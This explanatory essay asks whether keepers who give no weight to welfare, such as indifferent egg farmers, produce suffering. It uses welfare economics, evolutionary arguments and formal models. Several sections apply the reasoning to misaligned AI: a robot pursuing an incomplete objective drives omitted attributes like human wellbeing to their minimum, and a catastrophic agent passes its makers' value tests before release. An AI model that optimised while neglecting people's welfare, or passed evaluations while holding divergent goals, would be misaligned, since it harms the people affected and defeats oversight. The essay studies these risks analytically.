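# Does keeping sentient beings for their usefulness, without caring about their welfare, lead to suffering?

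## The question and the argument in outline

People keep animals for eggs, milk, wool, labour and research, and some people have kept other people for their work. The keeper is whoever controls these beings' lives, such as a farmer, a firm or an institution. The keeper wants something from them and may also care how their lives feel to them. If the keeper does not care at all, what kind of lives should we expect them to have?

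An owner who cares only about eggs might house a hen well, because healthy hens lay more, or crowd her into a cage, because space costs money. Her comforts and discomforts might also roughly cancel out, since the owner aims at neither. One line of argument holds that we should expect a bad life for the hen, and for any sentient being whose keeper wants output and gives welfare no weight. The same reasoning applies to humans whom a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not want, might keep alive, though Sotala and Gloor note that earlier work on such AI mostly took human extinction as the worst case.

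### Terms

A sentient being has experiences that feel good or bad to it. In *The Edge of Sentience*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this a "capacity to have valenced experiences" (quoted in Tague's 2024 review of the book). In this argument, welfare means how well or badly a being's life goes for it, mainly in how that life feels to it. *Towards Welfare Biology*, by the economist Ng (1995), defines welfare similarly, as enjoyment minus suffering. Animal scientists often use the word more broadly. *Can positive welfare counterbalance negative and can net welfare be assessed?* (Broom, 2023) applies it to an animal's whole state as it tries to cope with its environment, including any disease, even one it cannot feel.

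Fordyce calls suffering an aversive or negative subjective mental state, and Shevlin, in *Negative valence, felt unpleasantness, and animal welfare*, also ties it to conscious experiences that feel bad. The argument about keepers concerns strong or lasting pain, fear, frustration and deprivation. Shevlin warns that an animal's preference for one condition does not show that the other feels bad, which matters for almost all the animal evidence. A person, for example, can prefer a room at 17°C without finding 21°C unpleasant. The agricultural economists Lusk and Norwood (2011), in *Animal Welfare Economics*, cite experiments in which hens chose outdoor access over cages, but those choices do not by themselves show that the cage feels bad. Shevlin looks for further evidence that the animal trades the state off against other bad states and that it seeks to be rid of the feeling itself, as a patient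 in pain might accept a sedative that leaves the injury untouched.

A neutral life is one whose good and bad experiences balance, or which contains neither. *What is a neutral life like?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as a life whose creation neither raises nor lowers total welfare.

Instrumental use means keeping a being only for what it yields towards the keeper's goal. It is easy to confuse this with cruelty, and a formula helps to separate the two. Suppose a keeper picks whatever option maximizes

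value of output − cost + *w* × welfare of the beings kept.

A cruel keeper has a negative *w* and will accept a loss to make the hen suffer, while an indifferent keeper has a *w* of exactly zero. An indifferent optimizer is an indifferent keeper that is also effective at getting what it wants.

Even a small positive *w* may have large effects. The economist McInerney (2002), in *Animal welfare: ethics, economics and productivity*, argues from diminishing returns that where farming is already intensive, giving up a little output can improve welfare appreciably. A keeper who cared only slightly would accept that trade, whereas an indifferent one would not. But the keeper has to care about the animals' welfare in particular. A farmer who likes glossy plumage cares about hens in a way, but will spend money on their feathers rather than their welfare. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*,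 a supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that most ways an AI could care a little about people would not give them good lives.

Farmers rarely keep animals purely for their usefulness, with no concern for their welfare. Lusk and Norwood remark that many producers care passionately about their animals, and McInerney points out that the law in modern societies forbids practices below some minimum standard. Farms therefore provide evidence about the effects of weak or constrained concern more often than about the effects of having no concern at all.

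### The premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. The keeper gives the welfare of the beings no weight.
2. Providing for their welfare usually costs something.
3. The beings have evolved feelings that respond to deprivation with distress.
4. They stay useful while distressed.
5. The keeper does not remove their capacity to suffer.

So their lives tend to go badly.

"Tend" is the right word because the premises don't prove that any particular hen will have a bad life. They give a reason to expect one, and that reason is weaker where a premise doesn't hold.

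Farmers dispute the claim about cost more than any other. *Animal welfare and efficient farming* lists ways in which better welfare pays: fewer deaths, better health, less medication and higher prices. McInerney (2016), in *In what sense does animal welfare have an economic value?*, writes that improving welfare has "an inevitable economic cost". The two can be reconciled if some improvements pay for themselves and others do not. An indifferent keeper will make all the improvements that pay for themselves and no others, so the argument concerns the rest.

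McInerney drew this as a curve in a 2002 lecture. It starts with animals living roughly as they would in the wild. At first, food, shelter and treatment for disease raise both productivity and welfare. Past a certain level, raising output further lowers welfare, and at the far end the animals are under so much stress that they cannot survive and the system collapses. McInerney says that if nobody values welfare, the rational course is to run as close to collapse as is prudent. The curve is a conceptual model that McInerney did not derive from data. NZIER, an economics consultancy in New Zealand, uses a similar curve and doubts that any commercial farm operates at the point where welfare is highest, because farmers can charge for output but often cannot charge for welfare.

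Lusk and Norwood illustrate the idea with invented numbers. Their egg producer has a barn with 50 million square inches of floor. Each hen is happiest with about 170 square inches and lays the most eggs, 350 a year, with about 150. Across densities, welfare and eggs per hen have a correlation of 0.99. But the producer's income depends on the barn's total output. If a hen costs $1 to keep and an egg sells for 10 cents, profit peaks at 1.97 million hens with roughly 25 square inches each. At that density each hen lays only about 108 eggs a year, but the barn yields 212.8 million, compared with 116.5 million at the density where each hen lays the most.

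The most profitable degree of crowding depends on the cost of a hen. If that cost rises to $10 and the curves stay the same, the most profitable allotment rises to about 80 square inches. Lusk and Norwood acknowledge that the real gaps may be smaller than the ones they drew. The direction of the gaps is less doubtful, because whenever an input such as space, bedding, labour or medicine costs money, it is more profitable to supply less of it than the animal would choose.

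The example also shows how little the fourth premise requires. The crowded hen lays less than a third of what she could, and she is still worth keeping. Distress can greatly reduce output before an indifferent keeper has a reason to act.

The two remaining premises are about the hen and what the keeper does to her. A crowded barn would not harm an egg-laying machine with no feelings. But hens inherited their motives from ancestors who needed those motives to survive, and Broom observes that most strong preferences in animals are for things that help them survive, breed and fare well. The keeper saves money by withholding such things, but the hen still wants them. The argument would not apply to a keeper who bred or engineered the distress away, though the keeper would need a reason to do so.

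### The case for expecting neutral lives

A rival view starts from the same indifference but predicts that a hen's life will be somewhere near neutral. It holds that misery takes effort to produce, and that a keeper with a *w* of zero has no reason to cause the hen pain or pleasure, since the keeper gains nothing from either. On this view, anyone who predicts a worse life has implicitly assumed some malice in an agent defined as having none.

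Distress often reduces profits, which strengthens the rival view. Sick, frightened or injured animals grow slowly, lay poorly and die early, so the only incentive an indifferent keeper has is to treat them better. Lusk and Norwood quote the farmers' version of this argument, "Profitable animals are happy animals", and report that the animal scientist Stanley Curtis considered performance the best measure of a farm animal's well-being. Dwyer (2026), who grew up on a poultry farm, argues in *Happy as Larry. Either way, AI will feed the chooks* that battery hens are mostly happy, since only well-kept hens lay at the best rate.

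It is true that indifference supplies no motive for cruelty, but the argument in the numbered premises does not need one. The weak step is from "no push in either direction" to "near neutral". A keeper who ignores welfare still chooses by cost, and much of what hens want costs money, so saving money mostly makes them worse off. Dwyer's reason also rests on treating the best rate of laying per hen as the best return per barn, and the two differ greatly in Lusk and Norwood's example.

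Still, the rival has a good reply. We can infer from cost-cutting that the hen's life is worse than the best she could have had, but not how much worse. She also receives food, shelter, some medicine and protection from predators, which might keep her life above neutral even after every saving.

### How bad is "badly"?

The reply has force because "their lives tend to go badly" can mean at least three things, each stronger than the one before:

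- such lives contain avoidable suffering, which the keeper could have prevented at some cost;
- they contain more bad than good;
- they are worse than not existing.

Evidence for the first is not evidence for the third. If a hen breaks a bone that a better perch would have saved, she suffers avoidably, whatever the rest of her life is like. Lusk and Norwood's own formula for welfare illustrates the gap. At the most profitable density it gives each hen about 28 per cent of the highest welfare she could reach, a severe loss, and the figure is still above zero. (Not much hangs on that zero. Under the formula, crowding brings welfare down to nothing only when a hen has no space at all.)

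In discussing real farms, the economists Lusk and Norwood grant that many modern practices lower welfare, but they deny that this makes it clear that farm animals are better off dead. They argue that anyone who says so must accept, on utilitarian grounds, that killing all the animals now on farms would be better than letting them live on as they are, and that few people will accept this. This is a weak test of how the animals feel because people hesitate over mass killing for many reasons, most of them unrelated to the balance of pleasure and pain in a hen. Lusk and Norwood's judgments about particular animals are more useful. They think that beef cattle arguably live good lives, and they leave the case of sows in gestation crates open.

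The second and third conclusions also don't have to be true together. If only feelings count, a life with more bad than good in it is worse than no life, but many people seem to count other things too. The Happier Lives Institute, which researches wellbeing, collected published estimates of the neutral point on human wellbeing scales that run from 0 to 10. The estimates average 2.82, and people give higher answers when asked at what point wellbeing is neutral than when asked at what point life is worth living. Some respondents would apparently call a life worse than neutral and still worth having. A report by Britain's Farm Animal Welfare Council brought the phrase "a life worth living" into farm policy, and Yeates (2011), in *Is 'a life worth living' a concept worth having?*, tries to say what it means for an animal.

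The answer can affect how meat should be taxed. Espinosa and Treich (2024), in *The Animal-Welfare Levy*, calculate the meat tax that would account for farmed animals' welfare. Under total utilitarianism, which seeks to maximize the sum of everyone's welfare, they find that the levy is a tax if the animals' lives are not worth living and a subsidy if they are.

### Why net welfare is hard to measure

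Avoidable suffering alone doesn't show that an animal's life contains more bad than good. Someone has to add up the good and the bad. *Assessing animal welfare* (1992) divides assessing a farm animal's welfare into eight steps. "Summing up the net welfare" is the seventh, after the researcher has decided what matters to the animal, found ways to measure it, taken the measurements and interpreted them.

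Broom finds that few detailed studies measure good and bad welfare in the same individuals. One exception compared slow-growing with fast-growing meat chickens and found more signs of good welfare and fewer signs of bad welfare in the slow-growing birds. This ranks the two breeds but doesn't show whether either has a good life. Animals also hide their condition. A sheep with foot-rot, for example, may stop showing pain when a predator is near. Welfare Footprint's *Beyond Suffering* describes a bias towards studying negative events and proposes a way to add positive experiences to measures of pain. Until researchers do that routinely, a tally of recorded harms will make lives look worse than they are. Broom concludes that good welfare can often make up for poor welfare, though not in all circumstances.

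The scales used to measure welfare are another obstacle. The philosopher Fischer (2025), in *Beyond ordinal scales*, explains that the standard tools only rank conditions. One widely used model grades a welfare problem from A (none) to E (very severe) but doesn't specify how much worse an E is than a D. Such a ranking can show that one barn is worse than another, but not that a life is bad on balance, because that requires a zero point separating good lives from bad ones.

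Some economists have proposed scales for overall welfare. Fischer describes an index by Espinosa that takes five basic freedoms, such as freedom from hunger or from pain, and scores the violation of each from 0 (none) to 4 (very severe). Overall welfare is 1 minus the total divided by 15. A life with no violations scores 1, a life with severe violations (3) of all five freedoms scores 0, and a life with a negative score counts as worse than death. An animal with very severe violations of three freedoms and none of the other two scores 0.2, so its life counts as better than death. Someone who thinks unrelenting pain can outweigh everything else will reject that result, and nothing in the index shows that they are wrong. The formula weights the five freedoms equally and treats every step between levels as the same size. Fischer notes that many welfare scientists have declined to build such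 scales because assumptions of this kind are so contentious.

The zero point of welfare is in dispute even for human beings, who can at least answer questions about their lives. The Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) explains that if the zero is at 5 on a ten-point scale of life satisfaction, extending the lives of a great many people counts as a harm. If it is at 0, no life can be bad, even one of constant agony. Browning (2022), in *The Measurability of subjective animal welfare*, is more hopeful about animals and argues that scales with a true zero can in principle represent their felt welfare. If so, the zero is worth looking for, but we would still need to find out whether an egg farmer's hen is above or below it.

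## What optimization does to something it gives no weight

An egg farmer who gives welfare no weight still makes choices that affect how well the hen lives, and a simple mathematical model helps predict her level of welfare. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a designer and a powerful robot that works from an incomplete list of what the designer values. If we put the farmer in the robot's place and leave the hen's welfare off the list, the model describes an indifferent optimizer.

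### The model and its two theorems

In this model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content, with four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. Higher is always better, but resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all be high at once. The model represents this limit with a cost function that rises whenever any attribute rises, and only states whose cost stays within a fixed budget are possible. Each attribute also has a lower bound.

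The designer's utility rises with all L attributes, but the robot's objective rises with only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The other attributes are "unmentioned". The robot moves the world step by step through possible states to raise its objective as high as possible. On the website, a robot that pursues only revenue and engagement raises the designer's total utility at first but later lowers it.

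By Theorem 1, if the process settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lower bound in that state.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot has settled on a state where one unmentioned attribute, say the hen's welfare, is still above its lower bound. Lowering welfare slightly frees resources and leaves the objective's value unchanged, because the objective does not depend on welfare. The robot can then use those resources to increase something the objective does depend on, such as eggs. The new state is within the resource limit and scores higher, so the old one was not the best available, and the robot would not have settled there.

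In this proof, indifference guarantees only that the keeper loses nothing by lowering welfare. The cost function adds the separate assumption that lowering welfare also saves the keeper something, which is a strict version of the premise that welfare costs something.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state need not be bad for the designer, and their Theorem 2 gives two conditions under which it must be. First, for any utility level u, the states that available resources allow and that have utility of at least u must form a compact set. Loosely, anyone who keeps pushing the world in one direction must eventually reach a state that either exceeds those resources or has utility below u. Second, some attribute that the objective omits must have a low enough lower bound. If both conditions hold, optimizing the incomplete objective eventually brings utility down to u or below.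 Since u can be any number, only the lower bounds limit the damage. The usual way to meet the first condition is through diminishing returns, where each further unit of revenue adds less utility, or takes more resources, than the one before.

Theorem 2 is the less useful result for thinking about hens, though it sounds more alarming. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth (2026) finds its compactness condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it does not guarantee a loss. Neth gives an example with two goods, x and y, that cannot fall below zero. The constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, utility is x + y, and the optimizer cares only about x. It ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. Utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the optimizer started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each, because, as Neth writes, "the lower bound rescues us."

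The theorem's condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a lower bound. Surely an incomplete objective can do harm even if that harm has a limit. A hen's nervous system presumably limits how bad she can feel, so a theorem that requires harm without limit is the wrong one to apply to her.

Neth proposes a replacement called Actual Balance. It holds if some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Given Theorem 1, optimization then eventually leaves things worse than at the start. Neth also notes that the proof of Theorem 1 doesn't use the designer's utility, so we can judge outcomes by the hen's welfare alone. Actual Balance then holds as long as her welfare starts above its minimum. An effective keeper who gives her welfare no weight, and who saves by lowering it, will leave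 her worse off than she began. How badly off she ends up depends on how low that minimum is.

### Neglect and misery

Two small examples show how much depends on it. Let q be output and w the hen's welfare, with zero as neutral. (Here w is welfare itself and not the keeper's weight on it, which is zero throughout.)

In the first example, q² + w² may not exceed 100, which is the website's constraint reduced to two attributes. The farm starts with q and w both at about 7.1. The keeper maximizes q and can raise it only by lowering welfare, w. The highest possible w is about 4.4 when q = 9 and about 1.4 when q = 9.9. The process ends at q = 10 and w = 0, where the hen has lost everything that made her life good and her life is neutral.

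In the second, q + w may not exceed 14, and w can fall as low as −20. The farm starts with 7 of each. Again the keeper gives up welfare for output, and the hen's welfare reaches zero at q = 14. This time the trade continues, because lowering welfare from 0 to −1 allows as much extra output as lowering it from 7 to 6 did. It ends at q = 34 and w = −20.

Both keepers are indifferent to the hen's welfare, and neither wants her to suffer. The examples differ in whether pushing welfare below zero still frees resources. In the first it doesn't, because the square of −5 equals the square of 5, so making the hen miserable would use as many resources as making her happy. (Strictly, this breaks the model's assumption that resource use rises with every attribute, which the squares satisfy only above zero.) In the second it does, and the hen ends up miserable because the keeper keeps withdrawing things.

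The rival view is therefore right about worlds where causing misery takes effort, an assumption the first constraint expresses as a formula. This assumption fits beating a hen reasonably well, since that takes a farmer's time and yields no eggs, but it fits crowding her poorly. Floor space costs money at every density, so the farmer still saves money by crowding her further after her life has become no better than neutral.

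Neglect here means that the keeper stops providing for welfare wherever doing so costs something, and misery means that welfare ends up below zero. Indifference, together with the cost of welfare, predicts neglect. Predicting misery also requires that the hen's welfare can fall below zero and that the keeper still saves something by letting it. Theorem 1 cannot establish this, because it uses only the fact that some states are better for her than others, not where zero lies. If we add 20 to every welfare score in the second example and adjust the constraint to match, the keeper makes the same choices, but the hen now ends at zero. Whether animals fall below zero when a keeper merely stops providing for them depends on how they evolved.

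The gain from lowering welfare doesn't have to be large, either. In Neth's constraint, let x be output and y be welfare, and suppose that welfare can go below zero. At zero welfare, the keeper gets about 4.25 units of output. However far welfare then falls, output never exceeds about 4.32, an increase of less than 2 per cent. Lowering welfare from −5 to −10 adds only about 0.002 units. A perfect optimizer would still do it, because it gives welfare no weight. A real keeper would hardly notice so small a gain, so a hen on such a farm might have a tolerable life only because her owner didn't pursue it.

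This is one reason to be careful with the theorem. It describes where optimization ends, and Neth stresses that it implies nothing about how quickly optimization gets there. In the second example, a keeper who stopped optimizing at q = 10 would leave the hen at w = 4.

### When welfare pays for itself, or costs nothing

Farmers who insist that happy animals are profitable are denying the model's assumption that lowering welfare always frees resources. The assumption fails if distressed hens lay fewer eggs, as some evidence suggests.

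Suppose that in the second example distress also reduces output. When w is below zero, the farm loses w²/20 units, so the damage grows faster than the distress. At w = −20 the keeper saves 20 units and loses 20, which leaves output the same as at zero. Output is highest at w = −10, where it is 19. The keeper stops there, above the minimum, because any further distress would lose more output than it saves. The hen still has a bad life, though a better one than at −20.

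The more low welfare reduces output, the higher the most profitable level of welfare. With a loss of w²/4, that level is w = −2. It can also be above zero. If each unit of welfare below 3 reduces output by two units and saves only one, an indifferent keeper will keep the hen at 3. So the link between welfare and output can fully protect an animal, even when her keeper doesn't care about her. But the keeper chooses the point where lowering welfare further would lose as much as it saves, and that point has no particular connection with neutral welfare. In Lusk and Norwood's hypothetical barn, it is far below the best welfare a hen could have.

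A legal minimum works like a new lower bound. If the law in the second example forbids welfare below 5, the keeper chooses w = 5 and q = 9. We should expect indifferent keepers to provide only the legal minimum wherever higher welfare would not benefit the keeper.

An indifferent keeper has no reason to lower welfare when providing it requires no sacrifice. Suppose that q can be at most 14, whatever w is. Lowering welfare then gains the keeper nothing, so the proof of Theorem 1 fails at its second step. The keeper ranks a contented hen and a wretched one equally, and the hen's welfare depends on how the keeper breaks ties.

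Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two kinds of robot whose objectives omit some attributes of the world. The worst kind wrecks an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, and the designer's only safe course is to switch it off at once. An "efficient" robot lowers omitted attributes only when doing so serves its objective, and never changes more than it has to. A keeper who was efficient in this sense would leave the animals' welfare alone unless he gained something by reducing it. This reasonably describes a farmer who takes over a working farm. It is less helpful for someone designing a new barn, where there is no existing level of welfare to leave alone and the hens' comfort may depend on which fan or floor the builder happened to have in stock.

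### How often an imperfect objective ends in catastrophe

An objective can neglect one attribute without causing an overall catastrophe. Two further papers from 2026 try to establish when an imperfect objective does cause one. Both concern AI systems whose objectives are meant to match human values but don't fully match them.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that pursues a fixed objective defined over outcomes. They compare two robots built without information about what their designer wants. A humanoid robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot with a randomly chosen goal rearranges the world to suit that goal. They call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between the performance levels of these two robots.

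Their main theorem sets a minimum on how much information about the designer's values the objective must contain for a fully capable agent to stay above the threshold. The minimum is the product of two factors. One grows with the difficulty of identifying a safe outcome. The other is roughly the number of safe outcomes the designer has to identify, since any particular one will probably be unattainable. They suggest that for an AI that maintains a company's software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need to describe millions or billions of them. The theorem makes the severe assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that the requirement is still likely to be enormous.

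They also show that, under mild conditions, an objective containing very little information can still improve on the starting point if the agent does not pursue it too hard.

In the settings Marklund and colleagues describe, the vast majority of outcomes are worth about zero, and an agent with an arbitrary goal ends up in one of them. The catastrophe they have in mind is therefore closer to neglect than to misery, though they add that much worse is possible, for instance if an agent maximized the exact opposite of what the designer wants. I would not apply this result to the hen, and neither should a defender of the rival view, even though it might seem to support that view.

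Most ways of rearranging the world would presumably leave nobody alive, and an empty world has about zero value. The argument about keepers, however, starts with a being that someone has a reason to keep alive.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) asks whether an agent could pass researchers' test of its values against human values before release and still be catastrophic. The paper defines an agent as catastrophic if, as its power grows, the world tends towards the worst state by human values. This has to happen however the agent optimizes, so an objective that ranks a good state and a terrible one as equally best does not count.

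Even so, such agents can pass very demanding tests. For example, a railway junction might have four switch settings, one of which makes two trains collide. An agent could agree with people about the other three settings but rate the collision highest, and it would still pass a test that allows disagreement about one setting in four. When no state is perfect in human eyes, the test excludes every catastrophic agent only if it allows no disagreement. In a world that varies continuously, no tolerance above zero is strict enough. The proof adds a spike to the human value function at the worst state. The spike is so thin that the test will almost never sample it, but a powerful optimizer will seek it out.

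Cross and colleagues note that many objectives that pass the test are not catastrophic. The objective with the spike is contrived, and they expect that under a strict test the most natural objectives will be well aligned with human values. They prove that catastrophic objectives exist but do not estimate how likely training is to produce one, which would require a probability distribution over the objectives that training might yield.

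They also examine agents that care about everything people care about but weigh it differently. For example, a restaurant's agent values both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction, but its best plan may sacrifice satisfaction completely, depending on how it trades one for the other. Similarly, in the second worked example, a keeper who gives the hen's welfare half the weight of output still drives it to −20, because each unit of welfare lost adds a whole unit of output. In the first example, the same keeper stops at a welfare of about 4.5. A little concern prevents much of the harm only where the last bit of output requires a large loss of welfare, as McInerney describes on intensive farms.

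The case for optimism about natural objectives gives little reason to expect that a hen will fare well. It applies to agents whose values agree with human values almost everywhere, but a keeper who gives the hen's welfare no weight has values that conflict with hers whenever her comfort costs money.

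## The neutral point, and whether evolved animals fall below it by default

An indifferent keeper doesn't provide anything that costs more than it earns, so a hen goes without some of what she wants. That might leave her only a little less happy, or it might make her miserable, depending on how animals feel when nobody provides for them. There are four separate arguments that they feel bad.

### Two kinds of zero

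The hedonic zero point is the level at which an experience feels neither good nor bad. In *Negativity Bias, Negativity Dominance, and Contagion*, the psychologists Rozin and Royzman (2001) place sensations from inside a healthy body at about this level. People notice their stomach when it hurts but not when it works normally.

A whole life also has a zero point, and whether a life falls above or below it depends on how long each experience lasts as well as how strong it is. A hen who spends 23 hours a day at +1 and one hour at −20 ends the day at +3. If she spends 23 hours at −1 and one hour at +20, she ends it at −3. Showing that an animal's worst moments are very bad is therefore not enough to show that her life is bad overall.

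### False alarms

In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) argues that natural selection produces animals that become frightened far more often than they are in danger. He compares their defences to a smoke alarm, whose false alarms people tolerate because missing a fire is so much worse.

Suppose an animal hears a noise that might be a lion. Fleeing pays whenever

cost of fleeing < probability of a lion × cost of an attack.

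If fleeing uses 100 calories and a lion's attack does as much harm as losing 10,000, an animal that hears a noise should flee whenever the chance that a lion made it is above 1 per cent. When the chance only just reaches that threshold, 99 of every 100 flights are from nothing, even though the animal's fear is working properly.

Louder noises more often come from real lions, so the overall share of false alarms is lower than 99 per cent. Nesse's *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005) gives a fuller model, in which this share varies widely. If the harm is ten times as bad as the defence and half of all cues come from real danger, about 37 per cent of responses are false alarms. If the harm is a thousand times as bad and a tenth of cues come from real danger, the figure is 89 per cent, and the animal reacts to 91 per cent of harmless cues.

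Similar reasoning applies to how strong a response should be. In one of Nesse's illustrative curves, a defence three units too weak does about five times as much harm as one three units too strong, so selection favours erring on the strong side. It favours erring on the weak side where a strong response is itself dangerous, as with a fever high enough to cause seizures.

A farmer who shuts out every fox therefore doesn't end the hen's fear. Most of her alarms weren't caused by foxes, and a slammed door or a passing shadow can still set them off. She may get used to the door, since Nesse notes that animals respond less readily to a cue that has repeatedly been harmless and more readily after real danger. She should therefore become calmer in a quiet barn and jumpier if she is handled roughly.

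Although the smoke detector principle explains why fear is more common than danger, it gives no reason to think that fear is more common than contentment. A hen's welfare depends on how much time she spends afraid. If she takes fright a hundred times a year for a minute each time, and 99 of those frights are needless, she still spends less than two hours a year afraid. Nesse himself remarks that our alarms are not going off constantly.

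### Needs that persist until something meets them

Some bad feelings last much longer than a fright. In *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, Gloor (2026) separates the pain of a particular event, such as an injury, from background states such as hunger, thirst, cold, boredom and anxiety. An animal can learn from an injury and then stop hurting. Hunger's function is to make the animal look for food now, and an animal that got used to being hungry would stop looking, so the feeling has to continue until the animal eats.

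A wild bird that is cold can look for shelter, and she stops feeling cold when she finds it. A caged hen can't leave, so she stays cold unless her keeper warms her, and an indifferent keeper will do that only if it pays. The keeper doesn't have to do anything to her for this to happen, because she inherited a feeling that stops only when her circumstances change, and someone else controls them.

Gloor adds that background states should tend to be bad, because a body can need correcting in many ways and be just right in few. A hen, for example, is too hot or too cold at many temperatures and comfortable only within a narrow range. This argument is weaker than it looks, because we can't infer much about how long she spends uncomfortable from the number of ways she can be uncomfortable. A thermostat keeps a house near the right temperature for most of the day, even though many wrong temperatures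 are possible. Animals also regulate themselves, by moving into the shade or huddling together. The argument is stronger when an animal can't do these things.

Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, object that writers on animal suffering count needs but overlook the pleasure of meeting them. A hungry animal feels bad, but she then enjoys searching for food, tasting it and feeling full. A cold animal enjoys curling up in a den. These pleasures cancel at least some of the earlier discomfort.

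Rozin and Royzman give such pleasures less weight. They describe hunger and thirst as basically negative systems, in which fullness feels good only just after hunger. They also cite the economist Scitovsky's observation that people get little pleasure from air conditioning but are uncomfortable as soon as it fails. On this view, a keeper who meets all of a hen's bodily needs brings her to about the neutral point, with moments of relief on the way, and she stays below it if those needs aren't met.

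The disagreement matters a good deal for wild animals but less for neglected ones, because relief can make up for a need only if the need ends. A cold wild bird that reaches shelter feels the pleasure Browning and Veit describe, but a hen never feels it if her keeper leaves her cold.

A better objection is that even an indifferent keeper feeds his hens and keeps foxes out. Hunger and predators are two of the main reasons people give for thinking wild animals have bad lives, and a kept animal may be spared much of both.

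It is unclear how much she gains from the absence of foxes. Gloor writes that prey animals live with constant anxiety even when no predator is near. Browning and Veit agree that prey breed less and feed differently where there are predators, and that these effects disappear when researchers exclude the predators. But they doubt that the animals are always afraid, because an animal can be cautious without feeling fear, and because chronic stress damages the body, which gives animals reason to avoid it.

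They also discount laboratory studies in which rats and mice exposed to predators showed strong anxiety that was slow to fade, because the animals could do little to escape. That is a fair reason not to apply the results to wild mice, but it makes the results more relevant to caged animals near something that frightens them.

The argument from background states implies that the needs a hen's keeper can ignore without losing eggs will go unmet, and that she will go on feeling them. It doesn't imply that she will be hungry, cold, thirsty and frightened all at once. The studies of confined animals discussed next help to show which needs go unmet.

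### Would evolution have made common suffering milder?

If deprivation is common, evolution may have made it hurt less. This idea came out of a mistake in Ng's 1995 paper on welfare biology, which tried to derive the balance of suffering and enjoyment in nature from evolutionary theory. Ng observed that most animals have far more offspring than can survive, and concluded that suffering should exceed enjoyment under reasonable conditions, which he called the Buddhist premise.

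Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, found an error in the proof. In the model, producing feelings has a biological cost, and each species has a fixed budget for it. Let n be the number of animals that fail to reproduce for each one that succeeds. Success brings enjoyment E, which costs C_E to produce, and failure brings suffering S, which costs C_S. Selection makes the difference between succeeding and failing as large as it can, so it maximizes E + S subject to

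(C_E + n C_S) / (n + 1) = M,

where M is the budget per animal. The n in this formula is what undoes Ng's conclusion. When failure is common, the species pays for suffering many times over, so selection favours making each instance milder. There are then more animals suffering, but each suffers less, and the total can come out either way.

Groff and Ng illustrate this with feelings that grow as the logarithm of the resources the species devotes to them. Enjoyment is E = ln(αC_E + 1), and suffering, S, has the same form, where α sets how much feeling a unit of resources produces. Suppose that nine animals fail for each one that succeeds, and let M be the resource budget. If αM is 1, the successful animal enjoys 2.30 units and each failure suffers 0.11, so enjoyment far exceeds the total suffering of about 0.95. If αM is 3, the successful animal enjoys 3.00 units and each failure suffers 0.80,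 so the total suffering of 7.19 far exceeds enjoyment. The two cases differ only in how much feeling the budget can produce. This fits Groff and Ng's suggestion that the balance may lean more towards suffering in species with more intense experiences.

The correction doesn't show that animals have good lives. In *How Much Do Wild Animals Suffer?*, Groff stresses that suffering may still predominate and agrees with a commenter that such arguments deserve little weight. But some people have since used the idea to argue that common, hard-to-avoid suffering must be mild. Gloor calls this the Evening Out Argument and rejects most of it.

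Gloor finds it plausible that mayflies feel less pain. An adult mayfly lives for only a day or two, so it gains little from learning through pain to protect its legs. A baby sea turtle will probably die young too, but if it survives, it may need its flippers for another 50 to 80 years. Only turtles that survive can breed, so selection favours whatever helped them survive, which may include pain from injuries. High mortality among young turtles is therefore no reason to expect them to feel less pain.

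The argument also doesn't apply to hunger, which has to persist however common it is, or to pain that has no function. Gloor's examples are pain from internal parasites that an animal can't remove and from arthritis in old age, when selection is weak because the animal has already bred. Chronic pain has no equally common pleasant counterpart, because an animal in chronic pain can often still reproduce, while one in chronic bliss would probably stop doing what keeps her alive.

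Gloor concludes that we can learn little about the distribution of happiness and suffering from cost-balancing models, and that it is better to study the lives of individual animals. That seems right, and it means that pessimists can't cite Ng's original proof to show that a neglected hen is miserable, any more than optimists can cite its correction to show that she has got used to neglect.

### Animals in conditions they did not evolve for

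St Jules makes a different argument in *Changes in conditions are a priori bad for average animal welfare*. Because animals suit the places they evolved in, an arbitrary change in conditions should be bad for them on average. More food helps an animal and less food harms her, so a change in food supply could go either way. But if her fur or feathers suit a particular temperature, both warming and cooling harm her. St Jules claims that conditions like temperature, where a change in either direction is bad, are more common than conditions where a change in either direction is good. He could not think of any examples of the second kind.

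One commenter objected that some individuals prefer the new conditions, as when a warmer climate suits animals that were always a little cold. St Jules replies that they gain less than the others lose. Suppose that animals survive equally well anywhere within a comfortable band of temperatures and steadily less well outside it, and that the weather runs past the band by 2 degrees at each end. In his formula, the loss of survival is proportional to w² + x², where w is how far the weather runs past the band and x is how far the climate shifts. A shift of one degree raises the loss from 4 to 5, because survival falls more at the hot end than it rises at the cold end. The formula also implies that small changes do very little harm, since a shift of a tenth of a degree raises the loss only to 4.01.

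St Jules extends the argument to farmed animals, and to sentient AIs if their developers optimized their systems of reward and punishment for some purpose without considering welfare. A modern barn is unlike the places where the ancestors of hens lived. *Dilemmas for Natural Living Concepts of Zoo Animal Welfare* (2019) points out that even zoos that try to copy a natural habitat can't treat an animal exactly as if she were wild.

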